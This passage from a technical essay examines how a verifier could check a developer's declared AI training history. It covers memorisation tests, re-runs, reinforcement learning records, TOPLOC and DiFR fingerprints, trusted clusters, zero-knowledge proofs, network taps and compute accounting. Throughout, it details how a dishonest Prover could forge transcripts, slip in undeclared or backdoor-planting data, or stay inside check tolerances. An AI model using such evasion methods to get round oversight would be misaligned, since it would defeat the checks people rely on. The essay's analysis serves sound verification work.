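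The smallest addition to the GPT-2 run was 5% of a segment, or nearly 25 million of about 490 million tokens. Enforcing some rules would require catching much smaller additions, such as a few hundred poisoned texts of 1,000 tokens each, which would total roughly a hundredth as many tokens.

### Declared data left out

To test the opposite lie, declaring data that wasn't used in training, Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data and compared the results with an honest run. λ, calculated from a 1% sample with 20 random seeds, was low for honest segments and consistently higher even when only 5% of the data was missing. With half the data missing, the jumps in memorisation formed two separate groups, one for the data used in training and one for the data left out.

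Choi and colleagues did not re-run these segments. They infer from the trial with 50% more data that a re-run would also reveal missing data. That inference seems safe when a large amount of data is missing.

| False transcript | Memorisation tests | Weight changes | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined | Reacted when applied to older data | Large jump | Not reported |
| Invented checkpoints | Reacted | Blends chosen to avoid a jump | Not reported |
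| Undeclared data in one segment | No reaction | Spike | Clear mismatch |
| 5% to 95% of declared data left out | Reacted | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why undeclared data matter more

The memorisation tests detect when the Prover claimed data it did not use. Unfortunately, they miss data it used without declaring, which is what most rules are about.

Choi and colleagues list six things that a Verifier might want to learn from a transcript. One is whether the model received at least a certain amount of training, such as safety training required by a rule. Only this one mainly concerns data left out of training. Four are things the Prover would rather not declare: data from a forbidden source, more training than reported, a start from an earlier model's weights, or the use of a particular text. The sixth is whether the model has a backdoor. An auditor who searches the declared data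 for a backdoor will find nothing if the Prover did not declare the data that planted it.

The tests can still help indirectly. If a Prover leaves out declared data to make room for its secret additions, the weight changes may show no spike, but λ can reveal the omission. Under the proposed 5% limit on code, a Prover that used 10% and replaced declared text with the excess would have skipped 5% of the declared data, the smallest omission that Choi and colleagues tried.

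If the Prover adds the code on top of the declared data, λ stays low, and the Verifier has to rely on the weight changes and re-running. Records of how long the chips worked might also help, because more data take more computation. To enforce a ban on certain data, the random re-runs in step 5 are therefore probably the most valuable part of the protocol, and the Verifier should do many of them.

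### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated the whole protocol at any scale. Two groups have tested the memorisation part, both to compare it with their own methods.

Liu and Sharma added, removed or replaced token sequences in the training data of a small language model and spread the changes evenly over the run. The memorisation test could not reliably detect additions. Their own system replayed a random 1% of the updates and detected all three kinds of change almost every time, at least for the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

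This success depends partly on checking single updates instead of long segments. Replaying 1% of an 18,000-step run checks 180 separate updates, while the same computation would re-run less than a fifth of one of Choi and colleagues' segments. If 299 updates contain undeclared data, a 1% replay has a 95% chance of including at least one, but with ten such updates the chance is only about 10%. But the recording program has to run during training, because it needs the weights and optimiser state from just before each replayed update.

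The experiments in *OVIG* used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. A simulated Prover fine-tuned part of the model and secretly steered the training to change its answers in 100 chosen cases, going as far as each check allowed. With a memorisation test as the only check, the Prover succeeded in 86% of the cases, the same as with no check. These cases were easy targets because the model had been almost undecided in all of them. Still, one would expect the test to miss the steering, since the model did train on the declared data.

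The same experiments raise a problem for re-running. When the Verifier compared the re-run weights with the Prover's after every step, none of the manipulations of Qwen3-4B succeeded. With 400 steps between comparisons, 31% succeeded, and with 2,000 steps all did. The segments in the GPT-2 run had 1,000 steps. The tolerance in these experiments had to cover ten types of chip, which made it looser than a treaty might require. But an image model was open to manipulation in 60% of cases even with a comparison after every step.

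*OVIG* proposes comparing gradients instead. The Verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at its own re-run checkpoint and at the Prover's, then looks at how the differences are distributed over individual weights. This check stopped every manipulation in the experiments, even with 2,000 steps between comparisons. Comparing hashes would be stricter still where an exact re-run is possible.

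### Admitted limits

Choi and colleagues name several kinds of deception that their protocol may miss. One is adding a modest amount of extra data to a few segments, so they do not claim to detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. Others are making small direct changes to the weights, misstating the settings, and combining lies that the tests would catch individually. They tested none of these and leave open whether a Prover could use them without making the model worse.

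An exact re-run would expose any of these that changed the weights in the segment it covered, but the Verifier has to pick the right segment first. Small direct changes to the weights are also hard for Liu and Sharma's system to detect. When it replays an update, it checks a short summary of the weights and the value of one randomly chosen weight. If a change affects 1,000 of 100 million weights and does not alter the summary, the chance of catching it is 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in ten million. In their experiments, however, changes that did not alter the summary had almost no effect on the model's output.

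### Secret tests and the lack of proof

Nobody has proved that the combined protocol is secure. Shavit hopes it will still deter a Prover from cheating, because the Prover must commit to its transcript before it knows how the Verifier will test it.

The trials support the view that a forger can prepare for a known test. Choi and colleagues could make invented checkpoints pass the validation-loss check because they knew the Verifier would run it. A Prover that knows all the tests can run them on its false transcript and revise the transcript until it passes, but it cannot do this with a test it has never seen.

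The Prover's commitment can also be checked against later tests. If the rules require the Prover to keep its transcripts for ten years, cheating risks being caught by any test invented in that time. Discovery after several years would come too late to stop the model from being used, but it could still harm a company or government that wants to appear compliant.

The Verifier cannot measure how much secret tests deter lying, because that depends on what the Prover believes. Suppose the known tests have a 30% chance of catching a lie. If the Prover believes that a secret test has an even chance of catching the lie when the known tests miss it, the Prover expects a 65% chance of being caught. If the Prover believes that the Verifier is bluffing, the figure stays at 30%. A Verifier with no good secret tests can deter lying this way only as long as the Prover doesn't find out.

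A secret test is also poor evidence in a dispute, because the accused state can dismiss a result that nobody else may examine. The Verifier could avoid this by using secret tests only to choose which segments to re-run. Any accusation would then be based on the re-run, which a third party can check, and a false alarm would use some of the Verifier's compute without harming an honest Prover.

Randomly chosen re-runs offer much of the same benefit without a secret method, and their chance of detecting cheating does not depend on what the Prover believes. They therefore seem a better foundation for a treaty, with secret tests as an addition.

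Publishing the method also lets outsiders attack it before anyone relies on it. Liu and Sharma made a start by giving their software to an AI agent that used the language model Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. Liu and Sharma describe this as a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit, and a state would have far more time and expertise.

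## Reinforcement learning and data made during training

Choi and colleagues' protocol starts from a complete dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so there is no complete dataset to hash beforehand.

### Why the certified seed stops working

In a common method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and a program gives each answer a reward. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the simplest version, the training program subtracts the average, 0.25, from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for each of the others. The update then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. The updated model answers the next questions.

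The Prover computes the certified seed from the training data and needs that seed to start training. When the data are made during training, they depend on the weights, so even an honest Prover would have to know the data before it could start producing them. Committing to the data before training fails for the same reason, as Shavit recognised. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or to methods that train several models together.

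The extension for training in stages, which uses a new seed for each dataset, could still apply if each round of generated answers counted as a dataset. Each round would then need to have more possible data orders than the Prover could search.

INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained by reinforcement learning, would meet this condition. Each round produced 4,096 answers, which the training program used in eight updates of 512 (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). The answers can be divided among the updates in more than 2 to the power of 12,000 ways. But if a developer uses all the answers from a round in a single update, their order affects only rounding, and the new seed restricts almost nothing.

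The extension is also weaker than the original seed. The original works because a forger cannot know what the weights will be when its invented data is used. With a new set every round, the forger knows the current weights, and eight small updates change them very little. Data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction at the first update would probably still do so at the eighth.

### How much of training is affected

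In 2024, reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 chip-hours for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), about 0.2% of the 2.788 million for all of training. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

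This has since changed for at least some models. Cursor, which makes programming software, states in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model took more computation than pretraining its base model. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

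Cursor's figure is for a specialised coding model, and Scale AI has an interest in promoting its business. Even so, reinforcement learning is probably now a large enough part of training that a Verifier who checked only pretraining would miss much of what gives a model its abilities.

Counting training steps understates reinforcement learning's share of the computation. For INTELLECT-2, generating the answers took 4.5 times as many operations as the updates, or about 82% of the two combined. Wilhelm (2026) recommends in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that developers separately report the computation they spend on generating answers, updating the model and evaluating the answers. A treaty would need these figures too, because if it limited only the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, a Prover could stay within the limit while generating more answers per step.

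### What the record has to contain

Large runs generate answers and update the model at the same time, on separate machines. INTELLECT-2 trained on answers from weights that were at least two steps old, and in earlier trials a delay of up to four steps did not reduce the rewards. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team, the machines can load new weights in the middle of an answer, so several versions of the model may have generated parts of the same answer. The training record must therefore identify the version that generated each token.

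Composer 2 also uses tools to edit files, run commands and search the web, and the responses influence what it writes next. During training, Cursor occasionally added new rewards to correct bad habits, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. An honest record would need to include every tool response and every change to the rewards. Cursor has also trained Composer on interactions with real users, which nobody can repeat.

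The Prover doesn't have to save every version of the weights. The Verifier can load the last checkpoint and repeat the updates with the recorded texts to recreate each later version in turn. It can then check the texts that each version is supposed to have written.

### Recomputing the generated text

Although the Prover can't commit to the data in advance, it can commit to everything that produces them: the starting weights, the questions, the sampling rules, the random seed and the reward program. Baker and colleagues outline a fix of this kind, in which the Verifier checks how the model generated its data.

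A language model scores every possible next token. A common sampling method adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "fish" have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the random seed produces the numbers 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.7, so the model writes "dog". A Verifier with the same weights, preceding text and seed gets the same totals, apart from rounding. If the record contains "cat" instead, the total for "cat" is 0.3 below the total for "dog", far more than rounding would normally explain.

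With exactly reproducible arithmetic, this would leave a forger less freedom than ordinary pretraining does, because the Prover could not choose the generated text at all. But the rules would have to fix the seed for every answer, because a Prover that could try 1,000 seeds per answer could choose among 1,000 texts. The record must also include discarded answers, or the Prover could again select the answers it wanted by dropping the rest. INTELLECT-2, for example, drops a question if all its answers earn the same reward, because the model learns almost nothing from them.

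Without exact arithmetic, small numerical differences can change a whole text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different texts. The Verifier can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded text through the model and checking each token against what the model predicts from the recorded tokens before it. This is faster than generating the text again, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, so checking 1% of the answers would take about 0.2% to 0.3% as much chip time as generating all of them.

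Token-DiFR averages the gaps between the recorded tokens and the winning ones. When both sides used the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting a subtler change, the storage of some intermediate values in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard version did not detect a small change in the sampling rules when the two sides used different chips, but did when they used the same setup.

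These tests covered faulty settings and settings that use less compute, but not a Prover that tries to steer training. Such a Prover could exploit the remaining 2% of tokens. If it could choose freely between two tokens at 200 places in a 10,000-token text, it could produce 2²⁰⁰ different texts. The model might plausibly have written any of them, but exact arithmetic would be safer.

Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the last layer for every 32 tokens. The Verifier recomputes these values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its order of magnitude. At most 28 of the 128 differed in honest repetitions with other chips or software, and at least 67 differed when Ong and colleagues secretly altered the prompt. With a limit of 38 differences,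 the method made no errors in their tests.

| Method | What the Verifier compares | Needs the random seed | Extra data per token | Can show that the model sampled the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Largest internal values | No | About 8 bytes | No |
| Activation-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Compressed internal values | No | About 0.3 to 7 bytes to detect the 8-bit change | No |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens | Yes | None | Yes |

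The last column matters most for reinforcement learning. A Prover could take a text from anywhere, run it through the declared model and record the correct internal values. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say that such fingerprints prove only that someone could reconstruct the values from the text. The Verifier also has to check the sampling to confirm that the model wrote the text.

Ong and colleagues add that slight updates to a model are much harder to detect than a change of model. Neighbouring versions in a reinforcement-learning run differ by such slight updates, so the Verifier may be unable to tell whether an answer came from the declared version or from one a few steps earlier. Since INTELLECT-2's trials tolerated delays of this size, an honest mistake would probably do little harm, but the uncertainty makes forgery somewhat easier.

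### TOPLOC on untrusted machines

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC for INTELLECT-2 because volunteers generated the answers on their own machines, while the company updated the model on a trusted cluster. Every answer came with a TOPLOC record, and making these records slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted machines checked a random sample, usually within a minute, and the system expelled any volunteer whose file failed the check.

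The company added several checks on sampling. To stop volunteers from picking easy questions, it used a formula to select the questions based on the machine's address, the step number and the number of earlier submissions. To stop volunteers from cutting answers short to save work, it required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model assigned a probability above 10%. The checkers also looked for tokens to which the declared model assigned very low probabilities, a sign that a smaller model had written the text.

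This last check is statistical, and a determined Prover might get around it. Karvonen and colleagues defeated a similar test, based on the average probability of the tokens, by adjusting how randomly the model sampled. Prime Intellect also controlled the updates and only had to catch dishonest helpers. Under a treaty, the Prover controls the generation and the updates, so the Verifier would need to check the generation with Token-DiFR or exact recomputation, and re-run the updates.

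### Rewards, tools and human feedback

Even if the Verifier confirms every token and every update, the Prover may have lied about the rewards. Suppose the model gives two answers to a question, one safe and one dangerous. If the safe answer gets a reward of 1 and the dangerous one gets 0, the model learns to give the safe answer, but swapping the rewards teaches it the opposite from the same two texts. If the Prover records the rewards it used but lies about where they came from, a re-run of the update will still match.

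The Verifier must therefore also recompute the rewards. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, or for code that must pass a set of tests. But INTELLECT-2's checkers only confirmed that the reported rewards were within a permitted range. The volunteers' machines ran the generated code, so a volunteer could have reported a reward of 1 for a program that failed.

Rewards may also depend on another model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to convert travel plans into a standard format before a program scored them. A Verifier would also need that model and have to check its outputs in the same way.

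On long tasks, the reward is a tiny part of the record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take more than a million tokens and end in either success or failure. Training on them gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens. The Verifier could check every token and still miss the reward, which determined what the model learned from them.

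The Verifier can only partly check tool responses. It can repeat a command in a copy of the original container, but a web search may give different results a month later. If the data centre logs all incoming traffic, the Verifier could use the log to confirm that the recorded response arrived, but not that the website was genuine.

Human feedback is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun a person's judgement. The people or companies that provide the ratings could sign them on delivery, which would prevent the Prover from changing them later. Baker and colleagues propose that outside suppliers confirm where data came from, but note that a Prover might compromise the suppliers. Compromising them would be riskier if many people took part, because any of them could become a whistleblower. The simplest option for a rule about what a model was rewarded for may be to require rewards that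 a program can recompute, but this would exclude much of the training developers now use to shape a model's behaviour.

### Training on another model's outputs

A transcript can be true and unique without showing where a model's abilities came from. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text written by another, often a stronger one. The travel-planning researchers gave 5,000 tasks to a DeepSeek model and kept 1,198 successful solutions. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on these solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 likewise learned some of its reasoning from the company's R1 models.

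Suppose a Prover secretly trains a forbidden model, has it write a million solutions and trains a small permitted model on them. The small model's transcript contains the true data in the true order, and every re-run matches the transcript. If the treaty limits computation, the declared run may be far below the limit, because the forbidden run used most of the computation.

Finding this requires a rule about where the data came from. The rule could require the Prover to name the model that wrote each synthetic text and supply the seed, so that the Verifier could test the claim with Token-DiFR. The named model would then need its own transcript. But Token-DiFR requires that model's weights, which a company that sells access to a closed model is unlikely to share. And if the Prover claims that people wrote the solutions, the Verifier has no seed to check.

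As a further safeguard, Baker and colleagues list a requirement that any model used for large-scale inference have a declared training history. This could expose a forbidden model that writes billions of tokens on monitored chips, but it would not catch one that writes 1,198 solutions, because that takes very little computing power.

### Models that start from earlier weights

Many developers start with weights that someone else trained. Cursor's Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, another company's open model with about a trillion weights. Composer 2.5 started from the same weights, and according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has not disclosed the data it added. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which was based on Qwen 2.5 and had already been through reinforcement learning.

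For such a model, the Verifier needs a chain of transcripts. The starting weights of each run must have exactly the same hash as the final weights of the previous run, since copying a file involves no rounding. Prime Intellect published its code and data, but these cover only the last run. The rest of INTELLECT-2's history would have to come from Alibaba, which made the other two models.

A chain can also save work when several models share a base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If that is right, a Verifier could check GPT-4o's pretraining once and reuse the result for each of them.

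When the earlier developer will not provide a transcript, the parties could agree to accept a list of open models published before a certain date, identified by their hashes. The Verifier would not know how those models were trained, but could be sure that the Prover had not produced them in response to the treaty. Without the cutoff date, a Prover could release a forbidden model under another company's name and declare it as its starting point.

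## Checking without revealing the model

Almost every check so far needs the training data, the code and the weights, which developers most want to keep secret. Anyone who obtained them could copy the model from its weights, or use the data and code to train a similar one. A company may accept that risk with a regulator in its own country. But a rival state acting as Verifier may want to steal the model, so it has to be able to check the training history without receiving the files.

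### The trusted cluster

The usual proposal is a trusted cluster, an isolated set of chips that both sides trust to run the checks without leaking anything. In Shavit's plan, the Prover first hands over only hashes, and the two sides later check the files together. In a trusted cluster, this could work as follows:

1. During training, the Prover sends the Verifier hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints, but keeps the files.
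2. After training, the Verifier chooses the segments it wants to test.
3. The Prover brings the files for those segments to the cluster, which has no connection to the outside. The cluster hashes them and compares the results with the earlier hashes.
4. The cluster runs programs that both sides have approved. These re-run the segments, apply the memorisation tests and check the rule itself, for instance by measuring how much of the data is computer code.
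5. Only the verdict, pass or fail, leaves the cluster, and the two sides then erase its memory.

Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar limits. They need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design, so engineers built systems that analyse radiation measurements and release only a yes or a no. Cankaya cites these systems as a precedent in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

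Even a pass-or-fail result reveals some information. If the Verifier could ask any yes-or-no question, 20 answers would locate a secret learning rate to within a millionth of its possible range. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of tests as well as agree on the programs.

The cluster also needs enough chips to re-run the chosen segments in a reasonable time, and these have to be of the same types as the Prover's unless training is exactly reproducible on other hardware. The Prover has to store its checkpoints until the checks are finished. For the frontier run assumed earlier, hourly checkpoints would take up about 22 petabytes.

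Mutual trust is the hardest requirement. The Prover has to be sure that no hidden circuit leaks its weights, and the Verifier has to be sure that no hidden circuit turns a fail into a pass. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say its development has to start early.

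### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover convince the Verifier that a statement about its files is true without revealing the files. The Prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the files that keeps it from changing them later without detection. It then proves statements about those files.

For training, the Prover commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), both sides know the network's structure, the number of steps, the update rule and the learning rate. The proof shows, without revealing the data or the weights, that this procedure produces the committed final weights when applied to the committed data and starting weights.

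Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the Prover claims that

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (2 0 / 1 3), A · B = (4 6 / 10 13)

where the slash separates the rows. The last number should be 12. The Verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies it by B and then by A, which gives (2, 7) and then (16, 34). Multiplying r by the claimed product gives (16, 36), so the claim is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a trillion steps and this check about 300 million. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to committed numbers, so the Verifier never sees the matrices.

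Producing the proof takes much more computing than checking it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs often use whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time.

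| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Training updates | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update of 64 examples |
| Kaizen | The whole training run so far | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per update of 16 examples |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning update of a small set of added weights | 13 billion weights | About 2 to 4 minutes per update |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on a given text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |

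The first two times are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and Kaizen does more. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, designed Kaizen so that each new proof also covers all the previous ones. However long the training runs, the Verifier checks only one 1.36-megabyte proof, which takes about a tenth of a second.

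VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the updates, according to Xia and colleagues. At that rate, the Prover in the assumed frontier run would need nearly 250 years on its 64,000 chips to prove 90 days of training. VeriLoRA also trains only a small set of added weights, so full training would probably be harder to prove.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model. Their system proves only a committed model's loss on texts the auditor chooses afterwards. A Verifier could use such proofs for memorisation tests without seeing the weights. For 1,000 texts at two checkpoints of a 13-billion-weight model, the proofs would take about 73 chip-hours. But the texts are public in this system, so it would not protect the Prover's data.

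### A valid proof of a false history

Even a perfect proof would not expose the false example x = 2, y = 3 in the one-weight model. The Prover can commit to the example and prove that it leads to the recorded weight, because that statement is true.

A zero-knowledge proof of training therefore establishes faithfulness, and can do so for every step rather than just a sample of them. It does not show that no other data would give the same weights, or that the Prover ran nothing else on its chips. The Prover still has to follow the rules on certified seeds and early commitments.

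Hiding the data also prevents the Verifier from seeing whether they are permitted. The Prover has to prove separately that they are, for example by running an agreed code-detection program on a random sample of the committed documents. That could work for a 5% limit on code, but a sample would probably miss a few hundred poisoned texts.

### The proposal for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for much larger models. To save computation, it proves random samples instead of everything.

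Before training, the Prover commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the model and training procedure. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers. Once this record is fixed, the Verifier picks steps at random. The Prover repeats them and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct and match the earlier hashes. Unlike most earlier systems, this one would also hide the model's structure.

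It would also check the arithmetic the chips actually performed. Earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation. The random check with A, B and r would not work on ordinary AI arithmetic, because the two routes round differently, so even a correct product could fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check 4,605 individual entries of each matrix product, including every rounding. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one of 33 million is wrong, the chance of finding it is about 1 in 7,300.

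For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that proving one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. They put the slowdown of the training itself at 2% to 10%, mostly from making the training deterministic. They measured only that part of the slowdown, using eight chips and a model with seven billion weights, and estimated the rest.

The cost of the proofs depends on the kind of lie they need to detect. By the paper's calculation, 49 random checks of the input would be enough to detect, with 99% probability, that a Prover used 10% more data than it declared. For other kinds of lie, the paper considers 1,000 full-step proofs, which would miss a run with 1% false steps only about 4 times in 100,000. These proofs would cost about $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training budget. The cheaper plan in the paper's cost summary, at $326,000, includes only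 ten full-step proofs, which on their own would miss a run with 1% false steps 90% of the time. If only one step in 100,000 were false, even 1,000 proofs would have a 99% chance of missing it.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the sampled audit as "detection-grade", estimate that a working prototype would take about three years, and list thirteen open problems. The one they consider most likely to force a redesign is that nobody has proved a full training step of a language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, which excludes much of current frontier training.

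### Recording the computation as it happens

This design includes the network devices because all the other hashes come from the Prover, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. Cankaya's draft makes such devices the main source of evidence. They record everything during training, and the Verifier later examines random samples.

A network tap copies the data on a cable. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, sends part of the cable's light to the tap. The tap hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. It runs no software, so an attacker has little to exploit. The Prover stores the data and keeps a list of what each stretch of it contained.

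The tap handles the Prover's secrets, so the Prover has to be sure that the tap sends only hashes. The Prover receives a copy of the tap's output and recomputes every hash. It also passes the signal through its own relay, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light. The tap gets a copy of what the relay sends, so the Prover cannot secretly change a hash. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect under a microscope.

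Cankaya also tries to avoid relying on jointly trusted chips when examining the samples. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party, receive the same files inside the Prover's data centre and run the same checks. Nothing leaves unless their results agree. Each cluster can use fast AI chips that its owner does not trust, as long as a much simpler device compares the results. The fast chips receive the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, so a manipulated chip lacks the answer it would need to fake.

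This is more realistic than waiting for a trusted AI chip, but it relies much more on physical security. Guards and sensors have to watch the cables, the visitors and any radio or sound signals around the clock. A device can also leak one bit by deliberately causing a disagreement, so the two sides need a limit on such faults. Nobody has built the complete system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that others would find its mistakes.

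Training is harder to record than inference, which is the use of a finished model. For inference, a few hundred chips can form a closed unit with taps on its outside connections. A training run needs a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the internal cables that carry the gradients. Those cables carry so much data that Cankaya expects the taps to record only a random sample.

Some mismatches will come from faulty hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one unnoticed error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run on 64,000 chips would then have about 0.6 to 6 errors an hour, so even an honest and fully deterministic run could fail an exact comparison in many of its hourly segments. Hashes of every step would help the Verifier find where an error occurred, though a Prover might disguise deliberate changes as faults.

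### How a record could replace uniqueness

If the Verifier has only the weights, it needs to rule out every other history that could lead to them. A record made during training lets the Verifier check directly which data the Prover brought in. Suppose the forbidden example x = 1, y = 3 entered the cluster through a tapped cable. The Prover can declare x = 2, y = 3 afterwards and the weights will still match, but the hash of the incoming data will not. The check relies on the assumption that the hash function is secure, which is much better tested than the assumption that nobody can forge gradient descent.

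This works only if the forbidden data had to pass the tap, and they might have been in the cluster's storage before the recording began. To rule this out, the Verifier could fill all its memory and disks with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces under a time limit. If the Prover had kept other files there, some of the pieces would be missing. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the memory of a unit of a few hundred chips, and hours for its disks.

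The Prover could also bring in both examples and claim that it used x = 1, y = 3 only for testing. Both hashes would then match, and it would again be unclear whether only one training history fits the model. But the Verifier would only have to consider data in the record, and any forbidden data there would already be suspicious.

### Accounting for all chip time

The Prover might instead carry out an honest run for the inspectors and a forbidden one on other chips or at another time. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to detect this. The data centre records what its chips did, the Verifier checks the records, and the Prover must show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

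How precise the account must be depends on the size of the undeclared run. Suppose a Prover has 200,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. In a year they provide 73 million chip-days. An undeclared frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use 5.8 million of these, or 8%, so an account that explains 95% of the chip-days would rule it out. A run of 10²⁵ operations would use only 0.16%, which would easily fit in the unexplained 5%.

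A Prover can also hide work by exaggerating how long its declared work took. If it reports that a run needed 90 days on 64,000 chips when good software could have finished it in 80, it gains enough time for another 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with power use and other physical measurements. They list estimating the best speed a given cluster could reach as an open problem.

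Most data centres also run models for customers, and the Verifier must check that this work is not disguised training. Random sampling makes even zero-knowledge proofs practical for this check. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all answers were false. This check does not cover chips that the Prover reports as idle.

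Another option is to make training impossible on the chips declared for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could send text to customers but not exchange gradients with other groups. A group could perform at most about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so it could not reach a limit of 10²⁵ in that time. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes protocols that use a similar difference between inference and frontier training, without making the developer reveal confidential information.

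### Chips outside the account

All of this covers only the chips the Verifier knows about. With 5,000 hidden chips of the same speed, a Prover could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, about a third of the assumed frontier run. The records of the monitored chips would be complete and true but would not include the forbidden model. However, the Prover could not easily run that model on monitored chips, because its weights would have to pass a tap.

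Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras in known data centres, which Scher and Thiergart think is possible immediately with enough access. They would then track new chips from the factory. But Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to find. No such system can detect a training run small enough to be done on the missing chips alone.

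Because the technical methods have such gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs from the chips themselves | Insecure chips and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with re-runs of declared work | Probably needs a trusted cluster |
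| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted signals and hacking | Hard for third parties to verify |

The last three layers could also reveal hidden data centres, and governments could use them with relatively little preparation. They do not require that only one transcript fit the weights, since an engineer who helped write a false transcript knows it is false even if it fits perfectly.

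Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If the six layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of detecting a violation, only 1.6% of violations would escape them all. The real figure would probably be higher, because some layers share weaknesses. For example, the taps and the sensors may both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data. A state that keeps a project small and its staff loyal also weakens both the whistleblower programmes and the interviews.
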